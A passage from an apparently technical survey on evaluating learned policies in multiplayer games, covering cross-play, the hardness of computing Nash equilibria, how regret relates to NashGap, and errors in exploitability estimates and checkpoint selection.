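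Vulnerability is low if a game nearly breaks up into separate two-player games, one between each pair of players, in which the two payoffs add up to a constant. Each player uses the same policy in all of its two-player games and receives the sum of their payoffs. The guarantee depends on two numbers:

- δ is the largest difference between a player's payoff in the real game and in the broken-up version.
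- γ is the most a player could gain in any one of the two-player games by changing its policy for that game alone.

With n players, vulnerability is then at most (n − 1)γ + 2δ. In each two-player game, an opponent's gain is the player's loss, so each of the n − 1 opponents can lower the player's payoff by at most γ. The error δ counts twice because it affects the player's payoff before and after the opponents change their policies.

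MacQueen and Wright use a small game to show why γ matters. Player 0 either relaxes or defends, and players 1 and 2 each attack either player 0 or each other. If player 0 relaxes while the other two attack each other, everyone gets 0. This is an equilibrium, because if player 1 attacked player 0 instead, it would win β from player 0 but lose β to player 2. But if players 1 and 2 both attack player 0, player 0 loses 2β. The game splits exactly into two-player games, so δ is 0, but γ is β.

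They then measured both numbers in three-player Leduc poker, using 30 batches of 30 runs from random starting points. On average δ was 0.009 and γ was 0.004, which gives a bound of 0.026, about 2.5 times the largest loss they found when combining policies from different runs. In a small three-player version of Hanabi, where the players get 1 if they succeed and 0 otherwise, some runs learned one code and others learned the opposite. Vulnerability in that game was about 1, the whole payoff.

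These results support their explanation for Leduc poker. They conjecture that the same is true of multiplayer Texas hold'em, which is too large for them to check directly.

### Choosing the partners

Cross-play usually pairs agents that learned by the same method, so it may not predict how well they play with other kinds of partners. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that in three-player Hanabi, agents trained with Other-Play scored 23.98 in self-play and 17.36 in cross-play, but only 12.18 with Clone Bot, a program that imitates human players. Hu and colleagues recruited 20 members of a board game club to play two-player Hanabi. The members averaged 15.75 points with an Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent.

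Held-out partners are partners that the agents never trained with. DeepMind's Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent games, includes standard tests in which the agents play alongside a fixed population of held-out partners.

Such tests are useful in competitive games too. In *Hidden Agenda*, Kopparapu, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2022) trained four crewmates and an impostor who tries to freeze them. In three of ten runs the crewmates learned to vote out the impostor, in two they won mainly by completing their task, and in five the impostor won by freezing them. The losing side did not get enough useful feedback to learn a counter-strategy. An impostor that beats the crewmates it trained with might therefore lose to a crew that votes well.

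However, the results depend on the choice of partners, as they do with any fixed set of opponents. A single DORA agent scored 22.8% against six copies of DipNet, an older agent trained on human games, but 2.2% against six copies of the agent that started from human games, then improved through self-play. Similarly, in the Stag Hunt, hunting stag does better than hunting hare only if more than three-quarters of the partners hunt stag.

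In general-sum games, NashConv also depends on the choice of partners, because it measures how much each player could gain by changing its policy while the others keep the policies they learned in the same run. Held-out tests at least make this choice explicit, and researchers can choose partners similar to those they expect the agents to meet.

Cross-play cannot replace NashConv either. If every run of rock-paper-scissors learns to play only rock, cross-play scores match self-play scores exactly, but NashConv is 2. Researchers can combine the two methods by calculating both payoffs and deviation gains for mixed profiles. In the three-player Kuhn poker example, this would reveal player 1's possible gain of 1/6 of a chip, which cannot be seen from the payoffs alone. The computation required grows quickly with the number of players, since 30 runs of a three-player game can be combined in 27,000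 ways.

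## Why equilibria are hard to compute, and what learning reaches instead

A researcher with a set of learned policies may want to score them, to find an equilibrium to compare them with, or to know whether a better equilibrium exists. These tasks differ greatly in difficulty:

- Scoring a given profile is easy if a computer can go through the whole game tree.
- Finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete, which probably means that no efficient method works for every game.
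- Finding the equilibrium with the highest total payoff, or deciding whether a game has more than one equilibrium, is NP-hard.

A method is efficient here if it runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the game's size.

### Scoring a profile

To score a profile, a program computes each player's best response to the other players' fixed policies. It works backwards from the ends of the game tree. At each of the player's information states, it weights every possible history by the probability that chance and the other players lead there, adds up what each action would earn, and keeps the action with the highest total.

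One pass through the game tree per player is enough to compute the best responses needed to score a profile. Li and Huang (2026), in *When Are We Near Nash?*, timed the scoring on a general-sum version of two-player Leduc poker. It took 0.15 milliseconds per profile, less than half as long as a single training iteration. In games too large for a full pass, researchers have to estimate the best responses.

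### What PPAD-complete means

Nash's theorem guarantees that every finite game has an equilibrium, but his proof does not provide a way to find one. Because an equilibrium always exists, finding one differs from most famous hard problems, which involve deciding whether a solution exists.

In 1994 Christos Papadimitriou introduced the class PPAD for problems of this kind. Its defining problem is End-of-Line, which *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation* (2026) sets out formally. We can picture it as a map on which every junction has at most one road in and at most one road out, so the roads form separate paths and loops. We know one junction with a road out and no road in, which is the start of a path. That path must end somewhere, and the task is to find its end or either end of any other path.

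We could solve this on a small map by following the road. But the map in End-of-Line has 2ʳ junctions, and we have only a short program that gives the neighbours of any junction. With r = 100, there are more than 10³⁰ junctions, and the road might pass through most of them.

A problem is in PPAD if we can efficiently translate it into End-of-Line, and it is PPAD-complete if we can also efficiently translate End-of-Line into it. An efficient method for any PPAD-complete problem would therefore let us solve every problem in the class efficiently. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

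In their survey, Li and colleagues trace the proofs that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete. The first proof covered games with four or more players. Two teams then extended it to three players, and Chen and Deng extended it to two. Under a standard assumption, the problem remains hard even after small random changes to all the payoffs, so the difficulty does not depend on finely tuned numbers.

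In two-player games, the Lemke-Howson algorithm (1964) finds an equilibrium by following a path along the edges of a geometric figure. The path can be exponentially long, though Sychrovský, MacQueen and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Nash Equilibria in General-Sum Games via Meta-Learning*, note that games where this happens are rare in practice. With three players, finding an exact equilibrium is complete for another complexity class, FIXP, as *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* (2026) explains. FIXP covers fixed-point problems whose exact solutions may be irrational.

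### How good an approximation can be guaranteed

Since exact equilibria are hard to find, researchers have looked for efficient methods that guarantee an ε-equilibrium with ε as small as possible. They scale payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, so any profile is a 1-equilibrium.

A simple method by Daskalakis, Mehta and Papadimitriou guarantees ε = 1/2 in any two-player game:

1. Choose any action for player 1.
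2. Give player 2 a best response to it.
3. Find player 1's best response to player 2's action.
4. Let player 1 choose each of its two actions half the time.

Player 1 plays a best response half the time and can lose at most 1 the rest of the time, so it can gain at most 1/2 by deviating. Player 2's action is a best response to the action player 1 plays the other half of the time, so player 2 can also gain at most 1/2. Player 1's gain reaches this limit in matching pennies, where player 1 wins 1 if the coins match and player 2 wins 1 if they differ. If player 1 starts with heads, player 2's best response is tails, and player 1's best response to that is tails. Player 1 then plays heads and tails with equal probability while player 2 always plays tails, so player 1 could raise its payoff from 1/2 to 1 by always playing tails.

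Later methods reduced the guarantee to about 0.382, 0.364 and then 0.3393 in 2007. Deligkas, Fasoulakis and Markakis reached 1/3 fifteen years later. In October 2026, Li and Li proved a guarantee of about 0.3095 in *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria*. They used OpenAI's Codex to propose and refine candidate algorithms and to develop the proof. Like the 2007 method, their algorithm first adjusts both policies in small steps to reduce the larger of the two gains. When small steps stop helping, it combines the resulting policies into a better profile.

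In symmetric two-player games, where the players have the same actions and payoffs, *Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Bimatrix Games* (2026) gives a method that guarantees 0.3 or slightly less. For three players, Li and Li report that the best guarantee is about 0.5.

These guarantees are weak by the standards of people who train policies. If both hunters in the Stag Hunt choose stag with the same probability, neither can gain more than 0.5625 by changing strategy, which is 0.14 after dividing by the payoff range of 4. Every such profile therefore beats the best guarantee for two-player games in general, even if it is far from any equilibrium.

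A slower method can reach any fixed ε above zero. Lipton, Markakis and Mehta proved that every two-player game has an ε-equilibrium in which each player chooses uniformly at random from a short list of actions, possibly with repeats. Such lists can be made by drawing k actions at random from each player's policy in an exact equilibrium. If k is about 12 log n/ε², where n is the number of actions, the lists are probably close enough to the original policies that neither player can gain more than ε by deviating. A computer can therefore find an ε-equilibrium by trying all possible lists. This takes quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but slower than an exponential. The search is still impractical. With 100 actions and ε = 0.1, each list has more than 5,000 entries, and there are more than 10²⁰⁰ possible lists for each player.

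There is strong evidence that no method can be much faster for small ε. In 2016 Aviad Rubinstein proved that if End-of-Line takes exponential time, then for some small constant ε any method needs roughly this much time. *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (2026) shows that the search time also has to grow with 1/ε² almost as fast as in the method of Lipton and colleagues.

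That result also assumes the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture, which concerns circuits whose gates do approximate arithmetic and whose connections may form loops. The conjecture is that finding values that satisfy even most of the gates is PPAD-hard (*Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria*, 2026). *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI has announced a proof of the conjecture in its original form, but still treats the conjecture as an assumption. If the conjecture is true, the lower bound depends only on the assumption about End-of-Line.

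For two players, nobody knows where between Rubinstein's very small ε and 0.3095 the problem becomes easy. With more players, even poor approximations can be hard to compute. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (2026) extends Rubinstein's lower bound to every fixed ε below 1 in games with a constant number of players.

These are all worst-case results. Typical games can be much easier, and Li and colleagues describe a method that finds an equilibrium of a random two-player game in polynomial time with high probability. If such a game has many actions and both players choose all of theirs equally often, neither can usually gain much by switching strategies, so they are close to equilibrium in payoff. With 1,000 actions each and payoffs between 0 and 1, the gain is usually no more than about 0.08.

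### The best equilibrium, or the only one

In 1989 Gilboa and Zemel proved that several questions about the equilibria of two-player games are NP-hard, including whether a game has an equilibrium with at least a given total payoff and whether it has more than one equilibrium. Conitzer and Sandholm later added more questions to the list and showed that some of the best values an equilibrium can achieve are hard even to approximate. Every finite game has an equilibrium, but the answer to these questions can be no, and proving that no better equilibrium exists may require ruling out a huge number of possibilities.

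Accepting approximate equilibria helps only partly. A search through short lists of actions can also look for ε-equilibria with a high total payoff, in quasi-polynomial rather than exponential time. But *Inapproximability Results for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Deligkas, Fearnley and Savani, 2016) showed that, under a common assumption about how hard NP-complete problems are, no method is much faster for ε below 1/8. The same is true of deciding whether a game has two ε-equilibria at least a given distance apart.

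Ten training runs may all reach the same equilibrium because they started in the same basin of attraction. The game may have other equilibria, and those may be no worse. In a large game, a researcher usually has no practical way to check.

### What this means for evaluation

Even in games that seem tiny, often no equilibrium is known to compare the learned policies with. In three-player Kuhn poker with five cards, each player has 20 information states with two choices at each. Ganzfried reports that a program that solved the four-card version in 1.1 seconds could not solve the five-card version in 8 hours, and knows of no exact method that can. Sychrovský and colleagues estimate that each player in three-player Leduc poker has about 10⁴⁷² deterministic policies, far too many for methods that need the game in normal form.

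A researcher can still compute NashConv in both games, but not the strategy distance or how far the players' payoffs fall short of those at the best equilibrium.

Suppose NashConv falls to 0.05 during training and stays there. In a two-player zero-sum game, we would suspect the method, its settings or the neural network, because some methods provably drive NashConv to zero. No efficient method has that guarantee in general-sum games, so the plateau may be due to the game as much as to the method.

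PPAD-completeness does not explain the plateau either, because it concerns how fast computing time must grow for a method that works on all games, and any particular game may be easy. The best evidence about the cause is how other methods perform on the same game. In five-card Kuhn poker, counterfactual regret minimisation did very well for the first several hundred iterations and then became much worse. Ganzfried's new method kept improving almost steadily on the same game, so counterfactual regret minimisation was clearly part of the problem there.

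### Games in which learning rules fail

Learning methods usually adjust the players' policies step by step instead of computing an equilibrium directly. In *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) asked whether any such rule could reach an equilibrium in every game. They considered rules in which the current profile alone determines what happens next, and nearby profiles lead to nearby profiles. Exact gradient learning in the Stag Hunt is one example.

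A learning rule counts as successful here if the equilibria are exactly the profiles to which play can keep returning, allowing for arbitrarily small errors. No rule succeeds in one variant of rock-paper-scissors, whose equilibria form a closed loop in the space of all profiles. A successful rule would have to draw the whole space onto that loop. Because the space has no hole, this is impossible for the same reason that we cannot shrink a drumhead onto its rim without tearing it.

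The test is demanding. A rule that always moves straight towards one particular equilibrium reaches it from every starting point, but fails the test because it also moves players away from all the other equilibria. The theorem therefore does not show that learning rules cannot reach an equilibrium in this game.

The result depends partly on the infinite number of equilibria. For any game without special ties among its payoffs, Milionis and colleagues constructed a rule that passes. The players move straight towards a chosen equilibrium at a speed proportional to NashConv, so they stop at any other equilibrium they reach on the way. But the rule requires finding an equilibrium first, which is PPAD-complete. The researchers conjecture that every rule that passes has this problem. If so, the main obstacle is computation.

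They also proved a version for approximate equilibria. With payoffs between 0 and 1 and ε up to about 0.09, some games have no rule that lets play settle at all of the ε-equilibria and nowhere else. This holds for a range of games around the original one, so it does not require exact ties. But in almost all of these games, a rule can still lead play from every starting point to an exact equilibrium.

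The theorem does not cover most practical learning methods. For example, it excludes policy gradients estimated from sampled play because they are random, and regret matching because it depends on past rounds. Milionis and colleagues point out that some random rules almost certainly reach approximate equilibria.

### Why low regret is not enough

Methods based on regret do have a guarantee in every game, but only that the distribution of play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium.

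Such a distribution can depend on coordination between the players. Regret compares what a player earned with what a fixed policy would have earned against the others' actual choices in each round. If we replace the record of play with each player's average policy, we keep how often each player chose each action but lose which actions occurred together.

Sychrovský and colleagues illustrate this with a game by Lloyd Shapley, adding a payoff for both players in one cell. Here is the game with an added payoff of 1/2.

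| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Centre | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Bottom | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

Suppose the players take turns switching to a best response, starting at Top-Left. The column player moves to Middle, the row player to Centre, the column player to Right, and so on. They pass through the six cells in which one player gets 1 and the other gets 0, then return to Top-Left. Each player earns 1/2 on average over the cycle. The best fixed action would also have earned 1/2, so neither player has any regret.

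But both players' average policies choose each action a third of the time. If the players follow these policies independently, they also reach the three cells that the cycle avoids, two of which have payoffs of zero. Each player then earns 0.389 and could get 0.5 by switching to Top or Right. The average policies therefore have a NashGap of 0.111, however long the cycle continues.

### An exact formula for two players

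Li and Huang found exactly how regret and NashGap are related in a two-player game. Let π̄ᵢ be player i's average policy over T rounds, π̄ the profile of both average policies, and ūᵢ the average payoff that player i actually received. The derivation has three steps:

1. Player i's deviation gain at the average profile is max uᵢ(πᵢ′, π̄₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(π̄), where the maximum is over player i's policies πᵢ′. Adding and subtracting ūᵢ splits it into max uᵢ(πᵢ′, π̄₋ᵢ) − ūᵢ and ūᵢ − uᵢ(π̄).
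2. With only one opponent, playing πᵢ′ against the opponent's average policy earns the same as playing it in every round and averaging the payoffs. The first part is therefore the external regret per round, Rᵢ(T)/T.
3. The second part is the difference between what player i earned during play and what the average policies would earn. Li and Huang call it the value correction, Δᵢ.

NashGap is the larger of the two players' gains, so

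NashGap(π̄) = maxᵢ [Rᵢ(T)/T + Δᵢ].

The two hunters in the earlier example alternate between both hunting stag and both hunting hare, and their regret per round is −0.5. Each earns 3.5 on average during play but would earn only 2.5 if they played their average policies independently, so the value correction is 3.5 − 2.5 = 1. NashGap is −0.5 + 1 = 0.5, although the hunters were at an exact equilibrium in every round.

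The same calculation works for the cycle in Shapley's game and for the two players who both play rock, then paper, then scissors.

| | Alternating hunters | Shapley cycle | Rock-paper-scissors cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average payoff during play | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Payoff of the average policies | 2.5 | 0.389 | 0 |
| Value correction | 1 | 0.111 | 0 |
| External regret per round | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
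| NashGap of the average policies | 0.5 | 0.111 | 0 |

NashConv is the sum of the players' gains, rather than the larger of the two. In a two-player zero-sum game, the players' value corrections cancel, so NashConv equals the total regret per round, and driving that regret to zero drives NashConv to zero. In a general-sum game, both corrections can be positive, as they are for the hunters, and minimising regret faster does not reduce them.

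The formula also holds if later rounds count more than earlier ones, as long as all the averages use the same weights. In a sequential game, the second step holds only if the average policy at each information state weights each round by how likely the player's own actions were to reach that state.

Regret-based solvers already track most of these quantities. They usually don't compute the exact external regret, but they can bound it from above by summing the positive regrets across information states. Combined with the value correction, this sum gives an upper bound on NashGap without requiring a best-response computation.

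### The extra term with three or more players

With several opponents, the second step no longer holds, because the opponents' choices may have been correlated. Li and Huang give a three-player example in which players 2 and 3 always get 0. Player 1 can stay out and get 0, or go in. If player 1 goes in, players 2 and 3 each choose 0 or 1, and player 1 gets 1 if they choose differently and 0 if they choose the same.

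Suppose player 1 always stays out, while the other two plan to choose 0 and 0 in odd rounds and 1 and 1 in even rounds. Going in would have earned player 1 nothing in any round, so there is no regret, and the value correction is also zero. But under their average policies, players 2 and 3 each choose 0 half the time and 1 half the time. If they choose independently, their numbers differ half the time, so player 1 could earn 1/2 by going in, and NashGap is 1/2.

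The missing term is the most that player i could gain from this difference between the opponents' independent averages and their actual play:

Lᵢ = max over πᵢ′ of [uᵢ(πᵢ′, π̄₋ᵢ) − (1/T) Σₜ uᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢᵗ)].

In the example, L₁ is 1/2 − 0 = 1/2. In general,

NashGap(π̄) ≤ maxᵢ [Rᵢ(T)/T + Δᵢ + Lᵢ].

This is an upper bound rather than an equality because the policy that maximises the regret may not also maximise Lᵢ. Here the bound holds with equality. With two players, Lᵢ is always zero, which gives the earlier formula.

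### Training a solver to avoid correlation

If correlation is what separates the outcome of regret minimisation from a Nash equilibrium, we could try to train a solver to produce less of it. Sychrovský and colleagues did this with meta-learning, in which a program improves a learning method by running it on many example problems.

Predictive regret matching adds a guess about the next round's regrets to each action's regret total, then chooses actions in proportion to the positive totals. As long as the guesses stay within fixed limits, total regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, even if the guesses are bad. The guesses can therefore serve another purpose without losing the guarantee of a coarse correlated equilibrium.

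Sychrovský and colleagues used a neural network to make the guesses and trained it as follows:

1. Draw games from a chosen family, such as versions of Shapley's game with different added payoffs.
2. Run the solver for 32 rounds on each game.
3. After each round, compare how often each outcome has occurred so far with how often the average policies would produce it if the players acted independently.
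4. Adjust the network's weights to make the two distributions more similar, averaged over the 32 rounds.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures the difference between the distributions and is zero exactly when they are the same. Training on a single processor took about ten minutes for normal-form games and ten hours for sequential games. In the experiments, the trained solvers generally came much closer to equilibrium than standard regret minimisers, and in Shapley's game NashGap kept falling for more than 10,000 rounds.

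Sychrovský and colleagues also proved a bound. If the divergence is ε and M is the largest payoff or loss in the game, then after T rounds

NashGap(π̄) ≤ C/√T + 2M√(2ε),

where C is a constant that depends on the game. The first term comes from regret and shrinks as the solver runs for longer. The second comes from correlation and shrinks slowly, since halving it requires reducing ε by a factor of four.

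The bound can be far above the true value. For the alternating hunters, ε is log 2 (about 0.69) and M is 4, so the second term is 9.4, although no hunter can gain more than 3. Li and Huang tested a slightly tighter version in two-player Leduc poker and found it was typically about 1,300 times the true NashGap. Late in training, ε was about one billionth, but the bound uses its square root, which is much larger, and has to allow for the worst effect that a correlation of that size could have on payoffs. The value correction avoids this problem because it measures the actual effect on payoffs.

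The bound can be false in sequential games with three or more players. Sychrovský and colleagues state it for any number of players, but in Li and Huang's three-player example, player 1 always stays out, which ends the game. The divergence and the regret are therefore both zero, while NashGap is 1/2. The actions of players 2 and 3 are correlated only in a part of the game that they never reach, so comparing outcomes cannot detect the correlation.

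Training a solver on a family of games does not get around PPAD-completeness, because the solver only has to work on games like those it has seen. When Sychrovský and colleagues trained a solver on versions of Shapley's game with added payoffs between 0 and 1/2, it no longer converged to equilibrium when the added payoff was between −1 and 0.

Reducing correlation doesn't favour better equilibria either. If two hunters hunt hare in every round, their play is uncorrelated, just as it is if they always hunt stag. Sychrovský and colleagues suggest that a different training goal, such as the players' total payoff, could lead the solver to coarse correlated equilibria with higher payoffs.

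## Errors in measuring the score: approximate best responses and chosen checkpoints

When a game is too large for exact best responses, researchers train or sample approximate ones, which can make a published NashConv or exploitability score too low or too high. Researchers also choose which policies from a training run to score, and this choice can change which learning method looks better.

### Exact best responses

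A program computes an exact best response by working backwards through the game tree. For example, suppose that in Kuhn poker player 1 always bets with the King, bets with the Jack half the time and checks with the Queen. Player 2 holds the Queen and faces a bet, so there are two possible histories:

- Player 1 was dealt the Jack and bet, with probability 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/12.
- Player 1 was dealt the King and bet, with probability 1/6 × 1 = 1/6.

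Calling wins 2 chips against the Jack and loses 2 against the King, which adds 2/12 − 2/6 = −1/6 to player 2's expected payoff. Folding loses 1 chip against either card, which adds −1/4, so the best response is to call. The program records the value −1/6 and moves on to decisions nearer the start of the game.

The program has to choose one action for both histories, because player 2 cannot tell them apart. If it chose separately, it would call against the Jack and fold against the King, for a total of 0. That would overstate what player 2 can gain.

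A full pass over the game tree visits every history and requires the other players' action probabilities at each one. Rudolph and colleagues wrote exact exploitability code for five two-player zero-sum games with between 6 and 27 million information states. One is a bluffing dice game, and the others are versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. The largest has 29 billion game states. Their program generates payoffs as needed instead of storing the tree, and scores a profile in roughly 30 to 90 seconds. They used it to compare seven learning methods over 7,000 training runs.

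No computer can search the full tree of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, so one alternative is to play the policies against each other. *NashPG* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports exploitability for Leduc poker and two of the hidden-move board games, and average payoffs from head-to-head play for Battleship and no-limit hold'em.

In a two-player zero-sum game, head-to-head results give a lower bound on exploitability. In Rudolph and colleagues' dice game, a policy from policy-space response oracles lost an average of 0.49 points per game to one from proximal policy optimisation, with each policy going first in half the games. A worst-case opponent would do at least as well, so the losing policy's exploitability is at least 0.49. But a policy that beats all its rivals may still have a weakness that none of them exploits.

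Rankings from such matches also depend on the opponent. In Dark Hex, one of the hidden-move games, the policy from policy-space response oracles and the one from ESCHER, a regret-based method, were almost equal when they played each other. Against proximal policy optimisation, however, the first lost 0.31 per game and the second lost 0.52.

### Training an exploiter

Researchers can also freeze the policies and train a new agent, called an exploiter, in one player's seat. The other players no longer change, so they are just part of the exploiter's environment, and any method for training a single agent can be used. If the exploiter learns the policy π̂ᵢ, its measured gain is

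uᵢ(π̂ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(π) ≤ δᵢ(π).

The inequality holds because the exploiter cannot earn more than a best response. Its gain is therefore a lower bound on the deviation gain, and a weak exploiter makes the policies look closer to equilibrium than they are.

Some weaknesses are much harder to find than others. Suppose a policy plays well except after one particular sequence of ten moves by its opponent, each chosen from three options. An exploiter that starts by moving at random will play that sequence about once in 59,000 games. If training stops before then, the measured gain will be zero.

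Approximate best responses can misrank methods even when every method's exploiters get the same training budget. Suppose method A has a true NashConv of 0.2 and its exploiters find 90% of it, while method B has a true NashConv of 0.5 and its exploiters find 30%. The measured scores are 0.18 and 0.15, so B wrongly appears closer to equilibrium.

Exploiters trained from different seeds can also find different weaknesses. Suppose we train ten exploiters against each of two methods, A and B. Nine gain 0.05 against A and one gains 0.4, while all ten gain 0.1 against B. A looks better on the mean gain, 0.085 to 0.1, even though one exploiter showed that at least 0.4 can be gained against it. The largest gain is the tightest lower bound on the true gain available, so it is the better number to report, along with the number of exploiters and their training budget.

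Even the largest gain an exploiter finds may be far below the true value. One check is to train exploiters for longer and see whether their gains keep growing. Another is to test the same exploiter in a game where the exact answer is known. Rudolph and colleagues' code makes this possible in games with millions of information states.

### Beyond zero-sum games

Rudolph and colleagues, Yu and colleagues, and *NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026) all study two-player zero-sum games. *NashDreamer* trains policies partly inside a learned simulation of the game and measures progress by NashConv. Although several things change in general-sum games, the lower bound still holds for any number of players, because the argument only requires the other players' policies to stay fixed.

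In a general-sum game, the players' current payoffs don't cancel as they do in a zero-sum game, so researchers must estimate each one and subtract it, which adds another source of error. They also need an exploiter for every player, unless some players have interchangeable roles and policies. An exploiter that raises its own payoff does not show that the other players would lose anything.

In general-sum games, head-to-head results give a lower bound on a profile's distance from equilibrium only when researchers replace one player at a time and leave the rest of the profile unchanged. Bakhtin and colleagues did this in Diplomacy by placing one agent among six copies of another.

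### Sampled payoffs

When researchers estimate payoffs from a limited number of games, the deviation gain can look too large. Suppose a player mixes evenly over ten equally good actions, so the true gain is zero. If each action's estimated payoff has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the action with the highest estimate will appear about 0.15 better than the current policy on average, purely because of sampling error.

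Ties like this are normal at a mixed equilibrium, so the error can be large where the score should be zero. The error also grows with the number of tied actions, to about 0.25 for a hundred tied actions. NashConv adds up the errors of all the players, so six players with ten tied actions each would have a measured NashConv of about 0.92 at an exact equilibrium. Sampling four times as many games halves the error.

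A better solution is to choose the action using one set of games and estimate its payoff using another. The new estimate is not inflated by the luck that led to the choice, so the measured gain in this example is zero on average. In general, the measured gain will be slightly too low, because the chosen action may not be the best one. Similarly, after picking the most successful of ten exploiters, researchers should measure its gain again in fresh games.

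Rudolph and colleagues followed this principle when choosing training settings. For each method and game, they tried 50 combinations of settings with three seeds each. They then reran the best five combinations with ten new seeds and compared the methods on the new runs.

### Bootstrap intervals for regret

Researchers who study games through simulation often call a profile's deviation gain its regret. Wang, Ma and Wellman (2021), in *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, leave sampling error aside, but refer readers to a 2014 paper by Wiedenbeck, Cassell and Wellman on bootstrap techniques for such games. The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. A simple version for regret works as follows:

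1. Simulate each relevant combination of policies many times and record the payoffs.
2. For each combination, draw a new sample of the same size from its recorded payoffs, allowing repeats.
3. Recalculate the average payoffs and the regret.
4. Repeat this many times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the regrets.

This interval covers only the simulation error for one fixed profile. It does not cover the variation between training seeds.

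The simple version can also fail near an equilibrium. In the example with ten tied actions, the highest estimate is always above the average of the ten, so the regret is positive in every resample and the 95% interval never includes the true value of zero. Resampling also adds noise to the already noisy estimates, so the resampled regrets average about 0.22, compared with 0.15 for the original estimate. Subtracting this difference as an estimate of the bias would still leave a regret of about 0.09. The bootstrap is more reliable when one deviation is clearly better than the rest.

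### Regret within a restricted set of policies

Population methods build up a set of policies for each player. The game in which players can choose only from these sets is called an empirical game. Regret measured within this game is again only a lower bound on regret in the full game, though it is convenient to compute because all the deviations it considers are already available. It is zero at any equilibrium of the empirical game, even if a player could gain by switching to a policy outside the sets.

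Wang and colleagues give a two-player zero-sum game that illustrates this. The table shows the row player's payoffs.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.1 | −3 |
| B | 0.1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 3 | −2 | 0 |

In the only equilibrium, both players choose B. Suppose they start with only A and add C, the best response to A. In the game restricted to A and C, both choosing C is an equilibrium, so the NashConv of that profile is zero. In the full game, each player could gain 2 by switching to B, so the true NashConv is 4.

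Even with the full set of deviations, researchers must decide which profile to score. Wang and colleagues compare two population methods on this game. Double oracle adds a best response to an equilibrium of the current empirical game. Fictitious play adds a best response to an even mixture of all policies added so far, counting repeats. Researchers had often scored each method at the profile it uses to choose its next policy, which gives the following true NashConv values.

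| Step | Double oracle: actions | NashConv at its equilibrium | Fictitious play: actions | NashConv at its mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 6 | A | 6 |
| 2 | A, C | 4 | A, C | 3 |
| 3 | A, B, C | 0 | A, C | 2.73 |

At step 2, fictitious play seems ahead, although both methods have found the same actions. At step 3, its score improves even though it has found no new actions. If we score both methods at the equilibrium of their empirical game, fictitious play gets 4 at both steps, which correctly shows a tie at step 2 and no progress at step 3.

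Wang and colleagues therefore propose using the same rule to choose the scored profile for every method. Ideally, the rule would choose the profile with the lowest true regret that the available policies allow. With only A and C, both players choose C about 59% of the time in that profile, and its NashConv is 2.45. The lowest regret never rises as a method adds policies, and it reaches zero exactly when the set contains an equilibrium of the full game.

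Finding the profile with the lowest regret is difficult because the search requires many best-response calculations and can get stuck. In one restricted version of Kuhn poker, Wang and colleagues searched and found a profile with a regret of 0.30, while the equilibrium of the empirical game had a true regret of 0.78. When the search takes too much computation, they suggest trying several rules and scoring every method with the one that gives the lowest true regret.

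The choice of scoring rule changed a result in Leduc poker. Projected replicator dynamics, a way of choosing mixtures that keeps every policy in use, clearly outperformed double oracle when each method was scored by its own rule. When Wang and colleagues scored both methods by the projected replicator rule, the two performed similarly at first, and the later advantage of projected replicator dynamics was smaller.

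When exact best responses are unavailable, researchers sometimes pool the policies from all the methods they are comparing and measure regret within the pool. Wang and colleagues tested this in a game where they could also calculate the true regret. Fictitious play had the higher true regret but the lower regret within the pool. They explain that method A may find a policy that does well against method B's profiles, while B finds none that does well against A's, so the pool reveals only B's weaknesses.

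When the game is general-sum, the empirical game may have several equilibria with different true regrets, so researchers also need to specify which one they score.

### Choosing a checkpoint

Researchers usually save policies at several checkpoints during training. They can report the last checkpoint's score or the lowest score at any checkpoint, called the trajectory minimum. The two can be very different. Li and Huang found that the NashGap of one of their solvers routinely reached its minimum and then rose by a factor of ten.

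If the scores are exact, the lowest score among a training run's checkpoints is a valid result, since the researcher can keep that checkpoint and use it. But a fair comparison has to score the same number of checkpoints for every method, because a method with more checkpoints has more chances of a low score. It also has to use the same kind of score for every method, either the lowest or the final one.

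If the scores are estimates, the lowest one is also likely to be too low. Suppose a run has the same true score at every checkpoint, and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The lowest of 19 estimates is about 0.18 below the true score on average, and the lowest of 128 is about 0.26 below it. With trained exploiters, choosing the lowest score in the trajectory tends to select the checkpoint whose exploiter fell furthest short of a best response. To avoid this, researchers can score the chosen checkpoint again with new exploiters and new games.

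In general-sum games, the checkpoint with the lowest score may also have lower payoffs than other checkpoints. In the Up-Left example with 2s in place of the 500s, NashConv starts low and rises before it falls to zero. If training stops before the score falls below 0.005, choosing the lowest-scoring checkpoint gives one from the early period, when the players earned about half as much as at the end.

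The ranking of methods may also change with the length of training. Holeček and Lisý compare methods after equal numbers of interactions with the real game, and their method's advantage is largest early in training. Rudolph and colleagues compare all their methods after 10 million steps, but their preliminary experiments suggested that every method would keep improving after that.

### The biased Leduc games

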